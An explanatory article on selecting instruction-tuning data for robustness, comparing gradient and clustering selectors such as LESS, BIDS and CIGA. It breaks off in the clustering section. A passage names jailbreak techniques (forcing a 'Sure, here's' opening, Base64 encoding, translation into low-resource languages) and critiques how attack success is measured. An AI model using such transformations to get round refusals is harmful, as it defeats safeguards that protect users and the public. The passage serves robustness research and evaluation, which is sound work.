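# Selecting a Small Training Subset to Make Language Models More Robust

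## What does it mean to choose training data for robustness?

Choosing training data for robustness means training a model on a small part of the available examples, selected so that the model still answers correctly when inputs contain mistakes, use unfamiliar wording or are designed to make it fail. For language models, the selected data is usually for instruction tuning. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. In instruction tuning, they train it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it follows requests instead of merely continuing them.

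The pool is the full set of candidate pairs. The budget is the number or share of them that may be used for training, and the selector is the procedure that scores or groups the pool and decides which pairs to keep. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) defines the problem formally. Given a pool D of N pairs and a budget b smaller than N, a selector π returns a subset S of exactly b pairs. The best selector maximises φ(θ_S), where θ_S is the model's parameters after tuning on S and φ is whatever measure of performance the developer cares about. The formula describes ordinary data selection when φ is accuracy on ordinary test questions, and selection for robustness when φ is accuracy on damaged or hostile inputs.

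Developers select training data to reduce costs and because large pools contain much repetition and error. Fu and colleagues cite LIMA, a model that performed strongly after tuning on 1,000 hand-picked pairs. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on a selected 10% of the pool beat models tuned on all of it in nearly every evaluation. According to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), a typical experiment picks about 10,000 pairs from a fairly small pool of 100,000 to 200,000, while widely deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions.

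### Loss, gradient and embedding

Most selectors work from one of three quantities.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer to an example. For a language model, it is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word of that answer, averaged over the words. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower the loss.

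The gradient of an example lists how fast the loss on it would change as each parameter increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If two examples' gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one will tend to lower it on the other. Gradient-based selectors use this to estimate influence, or how much training on one example changes the loss on another. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that one such selector, LESS, matched training on the full set with only 5% of the data.

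An embedding is also a list of numbers, but a model computes it from an example's content so that similar examples get similar lists. Two examples are near each other when their embeddings are similar. Clustering-based selectors divide the pool into groups of nearby examples and draw from each group.

A coreset is a subset meant to stand in for the whole pool. In their survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) define the ideal coreset as the subset that gives the trained model the lowest expected loss on new examples from the same distribution as the pool. A subset could meet this definition and still produce a model that isn't robust. If typos are rare in the pool, for example, they are also rare in the distribution, so the model could have the lowest expected loss and still easily make mistakes on text with typos.

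### Perturbations and how to score them

A perturbation is any change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Fu and colleagues give the example of replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction that asks for the average of four integers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs.

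Corruptions are perturbations that arise without an adversary, such as typos, blur and sensor noise. An attack is a perturbation that an adversary picks to make the model fail. The same edit can be either. Swapping in a random synonym is a corruption, but trying fifty synonyms and keeping the one that breaks the model is an attack, and the search usually makes the edit more damaging. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean withstanding attacks; in the wider sense, a robust model also withstands corruptions.

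Recent models still have trouble with harmless changes to their input. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), rewording questions about medical scans changed the answers of GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B in about 9% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order of the images changed GPT-5.4's answer in 22% of cases for one type of scan and 28% for another.

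Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and it is natural to compare it with accuracy on the same inputs after a perturbation. An average can hide poor performance on some kinds of input, so some researchers divide the test cases into groups and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For example, if a model tends to favour the first option in multiple-choice questions, grouping the questions by the position of the right answer would reveal a bias that the overall score might hide.

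The attack on chat models that gets the most attention is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request. For example, the attacker might append an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. A judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another model, then decides whether the response counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and a defender wants it low.

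This measure is much less reliable than accuracy, partly because it depends on what counts as one attempt. Many papers count a harmful request as a success if any of several tries works. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, and found that the first had 392 tries at each request while the second had one. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

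The choice of judge can matter just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and gave them to three open models. A keyword judge, which checked only that stock refusal phrases were absent, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Of 50 final responses reviewed from Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 merely translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help.

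Using the same judge throughout does not fully solve the problem. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate one should expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. They take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of successes on one model but also miscounts 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. With 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. Fourteen points of apparent difference in safety come entirely from the judge. Tuning a model on a different subset can easily change the style of its answers, so a comparison of two selectors by attack success rate is open to the same error.

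### Three uses of "robust data selection"

Papers use the phrase for three rather different achievements, and only one of them concerns how the trained model behaves under perturbation.

In some papers, robustness means that the selector's choices stay stable when someone rewords the examples in the pool. T-SHIRT, the method of Fu and colleagues, aims for this kind of robustness. It builds on Instruction-Following Difficulty, a score that divides the perplexity of a response given its instruction by the perplexity of the response alone (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss). A score close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helped the model predict the response, and selectors that use the score prefer high values below 1. Fu and colleagues found this score fragile. In their example with the four integers, changing "average" to "mean" made it drop sharply, though the pair was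 as good for training as before. T-SHIRT therefore adds small random noise to the embeddings of each pair several times and recomputes a refined version of the score each time. It shortlists the pairs with the highest average scores, then keeps those whose scores varied least. Models tuned on the resulting 5% beat models tuned on the whole pool by up to 5.48 points on average across eight benchmarks. These benchmarks, which include school mathematics and general question answering, measure ordinary ability, so the gain is not evidence that the tuned models cope better with rewording.

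Other papers use "robustness" to mean that the selector tolerates a noisy pool, typically one with wrong labels. Moser and colleagues report a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the labels deliberately made wrong. Training on a randomly selected 5% of the data gave 57.2% accuracy, down from 64.5% with correct labels. With a selector that prefers examples with large gradients, accuracy fell from about 40% to 10.8%, roughly the same as random guessing. This is probably because mislabelled photographs produce large losses and large gradients, so the selector tends to pick them. GraphCut, a selector designed to avoid redundancy, still reached 66.0% with the wrong labels.

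*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) deals with wrong labels by giving a language model two small sets of add-on weights. The method encourages one set to memorise the correctly labelled examples and confines the other to the mislabelled ones, then compares the two to decide which examples to keep. Such methods protect a model from bad training data, but not necessarily from bad inputs.

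In its remaining sense, the phrase means picking data that make the trained model robust, and this is the sense that matters for robustness as defined above. In *Data Selection Matters*, Yang, Liu and Wei (2025) do this for models that take both images and text. They perturb images and questions to find the groups of test cases on which a model does worst, then favour training examples whose embeddings lie near those groups. They did this because training on the full pool, or on subsets from existing selectors, tended to pass on biases in the data, such as a preference for answers in a certain position.

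### Keeping examples and perturbing examples

A second ambiguity comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack their own training examples and train the model on the results, with the correct response as the label. Generating the attacks takes a lot of computation, and researchers have reduced it in two ways, both called data selection.

One way to choose training data for robustness is to keep fewer examples. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) shrinks the training set and runs the usual adversarial training on what is left. Removing examples can even improve robustness. In one experiment in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the training set was 5,000 hard and 5,000 random photographs from CIFAR-10, and dropping the hard ones partway through training made the model more robust.

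The other way is to keep every example and attack only some. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) first runs a simple attack on the whole training set to find the examples on which the model is easily fooled. It uses adversarial training on those and ordinary training on the rest, and reaches comparable robustness 2 to 3.5 times faster. The budget here limits computation, but the model still learns from the whole pool, so a good result does not show that a small subset would have been enough.

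### What a fair test needs

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, also perturb only some examples, and their results show how much a selector can owe to its baseline. On CIFAR-10, a model with no adversarial training had 11.55% accuracy under attack. When they attacked a quarter of each training batch, choosing examples whose gradients agreed with the batch as a whole, accuracy under attack rose to 32.19%. That looks like a gain of over 20 points for gradient matching. But attacking a random quarter gave 30.23%, so the choice of examples accounts for about 2 of those points and adversarial training as such for the rest. (Another criterion in the same paper did considerably better than random.)

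In a hypothetical example, a developer can tune a model on only 5% of the pool and uses a selector that looks for pairs likely to help with typos. To test the selector, the developer should tune one model on the selected 5% and another on a random 5%, then compare them on clean questions, questions with typos and paraphrased questions.

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Typos (seen) | Paraphrases (unseen) |
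|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 80% | 60% | 62% |
| Selected 5% | 79% | 72% | 64% |
| Difference | −1 point | +12 points | +2 points |

Typos are a seen perturbation here because they were used in the selection. Paraphrases are unseen because they appear only at test time. The selected subset improves the score by 12 points on typos and 2 on paraphrases, so one sixth of the gain carries over. On these numbers, the selector mostly makes models robust to typos. If the developer had tested only typos, they would naturally have concluded that it makes models robust in general.

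The random subset has to be the same size as the selected one because the amount of data affects accuracy by itself. Comparing the selected 5% with the full pool would mix the effect of having less data with the effect of choosing it well. Small subsets sometimes beat the full pool on clean tests, so a selector that chooses no better than chance can look effective in that comparison.

One random subset may not be enough, however. In the CIFAR-10 test with wrong labels, the accuracy of random selection at 5% had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over five runs, not far below the gain on paraphrases in the invented example. The size of the test matters too. If each model answered its own set of 1,000 paraphrased questions, the 95% interval around a 2-point difference would run from about −2 to +6 points, so the "one sixth" could be anywhere from nothing to half.

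Comparing accuracies directly is also safer than comparing drops from clean accuracy. The model trained on the random subset loses 20 points between clean questions and questions with typos, and the one trained on the selected subset loses 7, an apparent improvement of 13. Accuracy on questions with typos improves by only 12 points, and the other point comes from the selected model being slightly worse on clean questions.

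If the developer tries several versions of the selector and publishes the one that does best on paraphrases, paraphrases no longer count as an unseen perturbation, because they influenced the selection. A stronger version of a seen perturbation doesn't count as unseen either. For example, Ye and colleagues trained against an attack that adjusts the image in 10 small steps and reported accuracy against the same attack with 40 steps, which is a harder test of a seen perturbation.

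## How does gradient-based selection work, and how can it be aimed at robustness?

A gradient-based selector estimates how much training on each example in the pool would lower the model's loss on a target set, and keeps the examples with the largest estimates. The target set is a small group of examples, sometimes fewer than ten, that show the behaviour the developer wants. Only the target set reflects the developer's aim, so a developer can select for robustness instead of accuracy by changing that set.

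### From one training step to a score

The score rests on what a single training step does. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on a target example t. If training moves the parameters by a small amount Δ, then

loss on t after the step ≈ loss on t before the step + g_t · Δ.

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The approximation is first-order, so it treats the loss as having a constant slope and ignores its curvature.

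In plain gradient descent, a step on a training example z moves the parameters by −η g_z, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Putting this in place of Δ gives

change in loss on t ≈ −η (g_z · g_t).

If the gradients are (2, 1) for z and (1, 3) for t, their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on z lowers the loss on t by about 0.05. If the dot product were negative, the step would raise the loss on t, and if it were zero, the step would have no first-order effect.

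A training run has many steps, and the gradients change as the model learns. TracIn, a 2020 method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, adds up the one-step estimates over the whole run. This works for a finished run, but using it to choose data is circular because later gradients depend on earlier examples, which the developer has not chosen yet.

### How LESS computes the score

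In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) got around the circularity by first tuning the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool. They tuned it for four epochs (passes through the data) and saved a copy after each. These four checkpoints stand in for the states the model will go through when it trains on the selected data. Much of the later work on gradient-based selection for instruction tuning builds on this method.

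This warm-up uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, LoRA trains 135 million, or just under 2% as many. Each gradient then has 135 million numbers instead of 7 billion.

The next step corrects for the optimiser. Developers rarely tune language models with plain gradient descent. They use Adam, which keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameters in proportion to

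Γ = m / √(v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore takes a smaller step than its gradient alone would suggest. Since the first-order formula needs the actual movement of the parameters, Xia and colleagues replace g_z with Γ(z), the Adam update that example z would cause, taking m and v from the warm-up run. The target example keeps its ordinary gradient, because nobody trains on it.

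Storing 135 million numbers for every example at every checkpoint would still take too much space. LESS shrinks each list to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Each new number is the sum of all the old ones, each multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections usually preserve dot products approximately, and the score is computed only from dot products.

A further correction deals with length. Because the loss is an average over the words of a response, longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. A selector that ranks by dot product therefore favours short responses, and Xia and colleagues found that this made the tuned models markedly worse. They use cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. The full score of a candidate z for a target set T is

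score(z, T) = Σ η_i cos(g_T,i , Γ_i(z)),

where the sum runs over the four checkpoints, η_i is the average learning rate in epoch i, and g_T,i is the average gradient of the target examples at checkpoint i. If the target set has several parts, such as questions in nine languages, LESS computes a score for each part and gives the candidate the highest of them. It then keeps the top 5% of the pool, and the developer tunes the original model on those examples.

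In experiments with a pool of about 270,000 examples, subsets chosen by LESS beat random subsets of the same size by 0.6 to 3.7 points across three models and three benchmarks of ordinary ability. Most of this gain depends on the warm-up. On Llama-2-7B, LESS averaged 49.3 and random selection 46.0. The LESS average fell to 46.2 with gradients from the untuned model, and to 47.8 with one checkpoint instead of four. The Adam correction mattered less, raising the average from 49.7 to 50.5 in a version that used the whole pool for the warm-up.

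LESS can treat two examples as similar even when they look different. For one Bengali question about a passage, LESS chose an English example of the same task, while two selectors that compare words or embeddings chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, including hate speech detection. This is encouraging for robustness, because the examples that best teach a model to cope with typos need not contain typos.

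### Swapping in a perturbed target set

To aim the procedure at robustness, the developer perturbs the inputs in the target set and keeps the correct responses unchanged. For jailbreaks, each target example would be a jailbreak prompt paired with a refusal. The selector then searches for training examples that lower the loss on these pairs.

Changing the target set takes little extra computation. Xia and colleagues spent 48 hours computing gradients for the pool on a single A100, a graphics processor used for machine learning, but those gradients don't depend on the target set and can be reused. The selection itself took less than a minute. A developer could therefore target typos, paraphrases and jailbreaks in turn, computing new gradients only for the few dozen or few hundred target examples.

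Unlike corruptions, attacks are tailored to a particular model, so the developer has to generate them against the warm-up model. After tuning, the adversary can search again, and the new attacks may have quite different gradients from the ones that guided the selection.

Xia and colleagues used only clean target sets, but they suggested replacing the ordinary loss with other measures, such as a stand-in for harmfulness. Research surveyed in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) has since confirmed that the choice of target gradients can steer a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy. The effect may not extend to perturbations outside the target set, and a small invented example shows why.

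Suppose the pool has three examples, a, b and c, and gradients have only two entries. The seen perturbation, which is in the target set, has gradient (0, 1), and an unseen one has gradient (0.8, 0.6). All five gradients have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product.

| Candidate | Gradient | Similarity to seen (0, 1) | Similarity to unseen (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
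| b | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| c | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.6 |

With a budget of one example, the selector picks c, which helps the most with the seen perturbation but the least with the unseen one. Choosing b would reduce the benefit on the seen perturbation by a fifth and increase the benefit on the unseen one by 60%, but the selector has no information about the unseen perturbation. Training on c still helps with the unseen perturbation here. If the unseen gradient were (0.8, −0.6) instead, its similarity to c would be −0.6, and training on c would make the model less robust to that perturbation.

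Carry-over from seen to unseen perturbations depends on how well the two target gradients align. Call the cosine between them ρ, and let s be the similarity of the selected example to the seen target. Its similarity to the unseen target must then lie between

sρ − √(1 − s²) √(1 − ρ²) and sρ + √(1 − s²) √(1 − ρ²).

For c, s is 1, so the range shrinks to the single value ρ = 0.6. With s = 0.2 and the same ρ, the range is about −0.66 to 0.90, which rules out very little. The midpoint, sρ = 0.12, is the natural guess if the rest of the example's gradient is unrelated to the unseen perturbation. On that assumption, a fraction ρ of the benefit carries over on average. A developer can measure ρ for any two perturbations they can produce, but not for one they haven't thought of.

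Selecting examples for one perturbation can also reduce clean accuracy. An example whose gradient matches the perturbed target may conflict with what the model needs for other tasks, and LESS does not check for this. According to *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026), maximising similarity to one target can select examples, such as medical misconceptions, that conflict with the model's general abilities. In the invented example, a clean gradient of (0.6, −0.8) would give c a similarity of −0.8, so training on c, the best match for the seen perturbation, would make the model much worse on clean questions.

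### Targeting several perturbations at once

Adding more perturbations to the target set may not solve the problem, because LESS scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any part of the set. If the developer adds the second perturbation from the table, the scores are 0.8 for a, 0.96 for b and 1 for c, so LESS still picks c. Averaging each candidate's two similarities would give 0.4, 0.88 and 0.8, which favours b.

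With real data, LESS can also favor some target tasks because their scores run much higher than others' across the whole pool. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this for ordinary tasks, using a target set with equal numbers of examples from seven benchmarks. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had some of the highest scores, so LESS filled much of its budget with examples chosen for MMLU. Even so, the tuned model often did slightly worse on MMLU than one tuned on a random subset. At budgets of 10% and 15%, LESS scored half a point below random selection on average.

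Their alternative, BIDS, arranges the scores in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each target example. It subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that each score is relative to the other candidates' scores for the same target. It then builds the subset one example at a time. In each column, it compares every remaining candidate's score with the average score of the examples already chosen, and it adds the candidate with the largest excess in any one column. Targets that the subset covers poorly have low averages, so candidates that score high on them are more likely to be chosen.

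| Average over seven benchmarks, Llama-3-8B | 5% budget | 10% budget | 15% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The gains are small, and much of the improvement over random selection comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. At the 10% budget, BIDS scored 23.4 on IFEval and random selection scored 17.8.

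Dai and colleagues did not use perturbed targets, but BIDS would transfer directly, with one set of columns for typos, another for paraphrases and another for jailbreaks. Without a correction like this, examples chosen for whichever perturbation produced the highest scores could fill most of the selected subset. BIDS can balance only the perturbations that have columns in its table, so it cannot account for unseen ones.

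### Rewording the target set changes the selection

When a target set contains questions with typos, the selection should ideally depend on typos in general, not on the particular ones in the set. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, tested how much LESS's selections depend on the target set's wording and formatting. They made five versions of each target set with the same content, selected 5% of the pool with each version, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the subsets. Jaccard overlap is the number of examples that two subsets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

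On LLaMA-2-7B, the overlap for LESS averaged 48.2% across five benchmarks. Two subsets of equal size with that overlap share about 65% of their examples, so roughly a third of each selection depended on wording. Two random subsets of 5% would share only 5%. The overlap was much lower in some cases, at 22.6% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and 13.3% for a set of school mathematics problems on a newer model, Qwen3-4B.

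Gu and colleagues propose a method called CIGA to reduce this sensitivity. For each layer of the model, it measures how large the Adam updates are and how much they vary when only the wording of a target example changes. After putting the two measures on a common scale, it subtracts 0.7 times the variation from the size and uses only the layer with the highest result. That layer was always near the middle of the model. CIGA ranks the pool by gradient similarity in that layer, then blends the ranking with a second one based on text embeddings.

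The average overlap rose to 58.3% on LLaMA-2-7B, and from 40.0% to 48.7% on Qwen3-4B. The choice of layer accounts for most of the improvement, since CIGA reached 56.4% on LLaMA-2-7B without the text embeddings. CIGA took 21.4 hours on one processor, compared with 74.1 for LESS. However, for questions in several languages on Qwen3-4B, the overlap fell from 62.8% to 50.0%.

These figures measure the stability of the selection, not the robustness of the trained model. As with T-SHIRT, the tests of the tuned models used ordinary benchmarks, and Gu and colleagues did not include reworded or damaged questions. On LLaMA-2-7B, models tuned on CIGA's subsets beat those tuned on random subsets by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 0.7 for LESS. Low overlap is not necessarily harmful, because a large pool may contain many equally useful examples, and a small change in the scores can swap one for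 another without making the subset worse.

CIGA might even be counterproductive for a developer who wants robustness, because it favours the layer where gradients change least when the wording changes. The effect of typos on the gradient is what distinguishes a target set of questions with typos from a clean one, so a selector that suppresses this effect could choose much the same examples for both. A simpler option would be to include many versions of each perturbed question in the target set. LESS averages the gradients within each part of the target set, so the peculiarities of individual versions would partly cancel out, while the features they share would remain.

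### Adding up scores ignores redundancy

LESS scores each candidate independently of the others. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that two copies of a high-scoring example therefore get the same score, although the second copy adds little. If the three-example pool above contained ten copies of c, they would fill a budget of ten.

The trouble comes from the straight-line, or first-order, approximation. Suppose the target loss is half the squared distance between one parameter and its best value, and the parameter is 1 unit away, so the loss is 0.5. An example that moves the parameter by half a unit lowers the loss to 0.125, and a second copy lowers it to zero. The first-order estimate is a reduction of 0.5 for each copy, or 1.0 in total, which is twice the original loss.

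Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing curvature. They start from influence functions, which estimate the effect of adding or removing an example and retraining the model fully, where the score in LESS estimates the effect of single steps. Let u_i be the estimated shift in the parameters due to example i, computed from its gradient and the curvature of the training loss. Let f be the target loss, H_f its curvature, N the number of training examples, and u_S the sum of the shifts for the examples already selected. The estimated change in f from adding example i is

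−(1/N) ∇f · u_i + (1/N²) u_S · H_f u_i + (1/2N²) u_i · H_f u_i.

The first term is the usual first-order estimate of example i's effect on the target loss. The second is positive when the example would change the target loss in the same way as the examples already chosen, so it penalizes redundant candidates. The last term corrects for the example's own step being too large for a linear estimate to be accurate. The selector repeatedly adds the candidate with the lowest total.

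Heo and colleagues first tried this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, selecting 500 to 5,000 training images from a pool of 5,000. Plain first-order selection did worse than random selection. Its small subsets consisted almost entirely of a few classes, and a network can't learn to recognise a class that is missing from its training images. Adding the interaction term made the subsets about as varied as random ones and gave a lower test loss than any of the alternatives.

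The pattern recurred when they chose 5% of the LESS pool to tune Llama-3.1-8B, selecting separately for each of seven benchmarks. Random subsets averaged 63.0, first-order selection 57.3, LESS 61.2 and the interaction-aware method 66.9. The interaction-aware method differed from first-order selection only in the interaction term, so its gain of nearly ten points is good evidence that redundancy was the problem. On one set of algebra questions, LESS scored 8.8%, against 24.7% for random selection.

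All of these tests used clean inputs. Redundancy is likely to do at least as much harm when the goal is robustness to a perturbation, because a target set built from one type of perturbation is narrow, and the training examples that score highest against it may be nearly interchangeable.

### Does the score find the right examples?

A high score should mean that an example teaches the model what the target set requires, not just that the two have something else in common. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in a case where they knew which sentences had taught the model. They trained one small language model on a full body of text and another on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical feature, such as reflexives ("the boy hurt himself"). For one feature, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance,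 which confirmed that the model had learned the feature mostly from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highest.

The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the feature. For reflexives, the best figure was 30%, although a simple search for matching words always found them. When the target was a fact about the world, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects. Plain gradient similarity, the method closest to the score in LESS, was consistently the weakest of the three.

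Many of the other high-ranking sentences were loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself" and not "herself". Others seem to have ranked highly by accident. For facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same magnitude, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. LESS scales gradients in the same way to stop short responses from dominating, but this may introduce a different bias towards short text.

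One technique from Sindlinger and colleagues could be useful for robustness. For reflexives and one other feature, ranking sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence was not enough. Subtracting their influence on an incorrect but otherwise nearly identical test sentence worked much better, because it removed everything the two test sentences had in common. The gradient of a perturbed question similarly mixes what the model needs to answer the question with what it needs to handle the perturbation. Subtracting the gradient of the clean question might isolate the second part, though they did not study perturbations.

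They examined pretraining, using small models of an old design, so the percentages may not hold for instruction tuning. Evidence from instruction tuning is more favourable. *LESSER* (2026) sorted the pool into bins by score and tuned a separate model on 500 examples from each bin. Bins with higher scores tended to produce lower loss on the target set. This relationship held in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task for the paper's own simplified version of the score, and it was somewhat stronger overall for LESS. The scores therefore seem to rank examples reasonably well by their effect on the target loss, even where it is hard to see why a particular example ranks highly.

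Xia and colleagues warn that reducing the loss on the target set does not always raise accuracy, especially when responses are long. This could matter a great deal for jailbreaks. Training might make a refusal ten times more probable, which would lower the loss substantially, but the model might still be more likely to comply than to refuse.

### What cheaper versions keep and give up

Most of the computation in LESS goes into calculating a gradient for every example in the pool at every checkpoint, and researchers have found several ways to avoid some of this work. The simplified score in *LESSER* uses gradients from only the model's output layer. Models tuned on its selections perform about as well as those tuned on LESS's, although the link between score and loss is slightly weaker.

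*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses a symmetry in the original formula. Since g_z · g_t equals g_t · g_z, a training step on t changes the loss on z by the same amount as a step on z changes the loss on t. A developer can therefore train the model briefly on the target set and see which examples in the pool have a lower loss afterward. This requires measuring each example's loss before and after training, but not computing its gradient. The same method would work with a perturbed target set.

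Influence distillation (Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, 2025) computes true gradients for only 4,096 randomly chosen "landmarks" in a pool of 200,000 examples. It also computes an embedding for every example from the model's first four blocks, which takes little compute. It then expresses each example's embedding as a weighted mixture of landmark embeddings, and assumes that the same mixture of landmark gradients approximates the example's gradient.

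Nikdan and colleagues' method selected examples 2.9 to 3.5 times faster than RDS+, a strong embedding-based selector, not counting a short warm-up. On Llama-2-7B, training on the 10,000 examples it selected scored 2.3 points higher on average than training on random ones, which matched training on the full pool, while RDS+ gained 1.85 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, RDS+ gained more, 1.65 points against 0.77. The theory behind the method includes a curvature term like the one in Heo and colleagues' work, but Nikdan and colleagues use a first-order version in practice because the term is negligible at their small learning rates.

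Relying on landmarks could be a weakness when the target is a perturbation such as typos. If 200 of the 200,000 examples in a pool contain typos, only about four of them will be landmarks. The method would have to reconstruct the gradients of the other 196 mostly from landmarks with clean text, and could easily miss what makes those examples useful.

*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that examples with similar gradients have similar scores. It computes one gradient for each example near the start of training and uses these to sort the pool into 150 clusters. It then treats the choice of cluster as a multi-armed bandit problem. It draws a few examples from each cluster, computes their full scores, and from then on draws from whichever cluster has the highest mean score plus one standard deviation. It stops after scoring 20% of the pool and keeps the highest-scoring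 of these examples, up to the usual budget of 5%.

On four benchmarks, models tuned on ClusterUCB's subsets averaged 36.8, compared with 36.3 for LESS with the whole pool scored and 34.6 for a version that scored a random 20%. In a separate check at one checkpoint, ClusterUCB found between 69% and 94% of the pool's highest-scoring examples, depending on the benchmark. ClusterUCB scores a fifth of the pool at each of four checkpoints, but it also needs a gradient for every example to do the clustering, which reduces the saving. In total, it computes 1.8 gradients per example, compared with four for LESS.

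ClusterUCB also lacks some of the convenience that makes LESS attractive for robustness, because the examples it scores depend on the target set. Moving from typos to paraphrases means drawing examples again and computing their gradients, whereas LESS can reuse the gradients it has stored for the pool. Wang and colleagues note that their method still ignores interactions between the selected examples. It uses clusters only to find high scores quickly, so most of the selected examples could come from the same few clusters.

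## How does clustering-based selection work, and why might coverage help?

Clustering-based selection aims to choose a subset of the pool that contains many kinds of examples. Unlike LESS, it needs no target set, so it appeals to developers who can't predict which perturbations the model will encounter.

### The basic procedure

The selector first represents each example as a vector, then groups the vectors into clusters, usually with k-means. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The selector then divides the budget among the k clusters and chooses examples within each one.

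The developer can cluster examples by their text embeddings, which tend to put examples on the same topic together, or by their gradients, which put together examples that would change the model in similar ways. The selector can give every cluster the same quota, set quotas in proportion to cluster size, or learn them. Within a cluster, it can choose at random, take the examples nearest the centre, or take those with the highest quality scores.

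How the budget is divided among clusters matters. Suppose k-means has sorted ten training examples into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, and the budget is three examples.

| Examples chosen from each cluster | Cluster of 6 | Cluster of 3 | Cluster of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (average) | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| One per cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional quotas, rounded | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Random choice includes the rare example with probability 0.3, while taking one example per cluster always includes it. However, taking one per cluster gives the largest cluster only 1 example, compared with an average of 1.8 under random choice. Proportional quotas never include the rare example, because its share of the budget rounds down to zero.

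Suppose the model gets 40% of test cases right in a cluster with no training examples, 70% with one and 80% with two. If the test cases come in the same proportions as the pool, proportional quotas give 73% accuracy overall and one example per cluster gives 70%. But choosing one per cluster raises accuracy in the worst cluster from 40% to 70%, which may be worth the lower average. A perturbation might also make more inputs resemble the rare example. If the middle cluster keeps its 30% share, one per cluster has the higher average once the rare cluster makes up more than 17.5% of test cases.

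### Dividing the budget

*OnceSelect* (2026), a method for models that take images and text, uses proportional quotas to preserve the mix of content in the pool. Compared with random selection, such quotas mainly make the number of rare examples selected more predictable, without raising the average. With a 5% budget, a cluster of 200 examples gets a quota of 10. Random selection would also take 10 on average, but the number would usually fall between 4 and 16.

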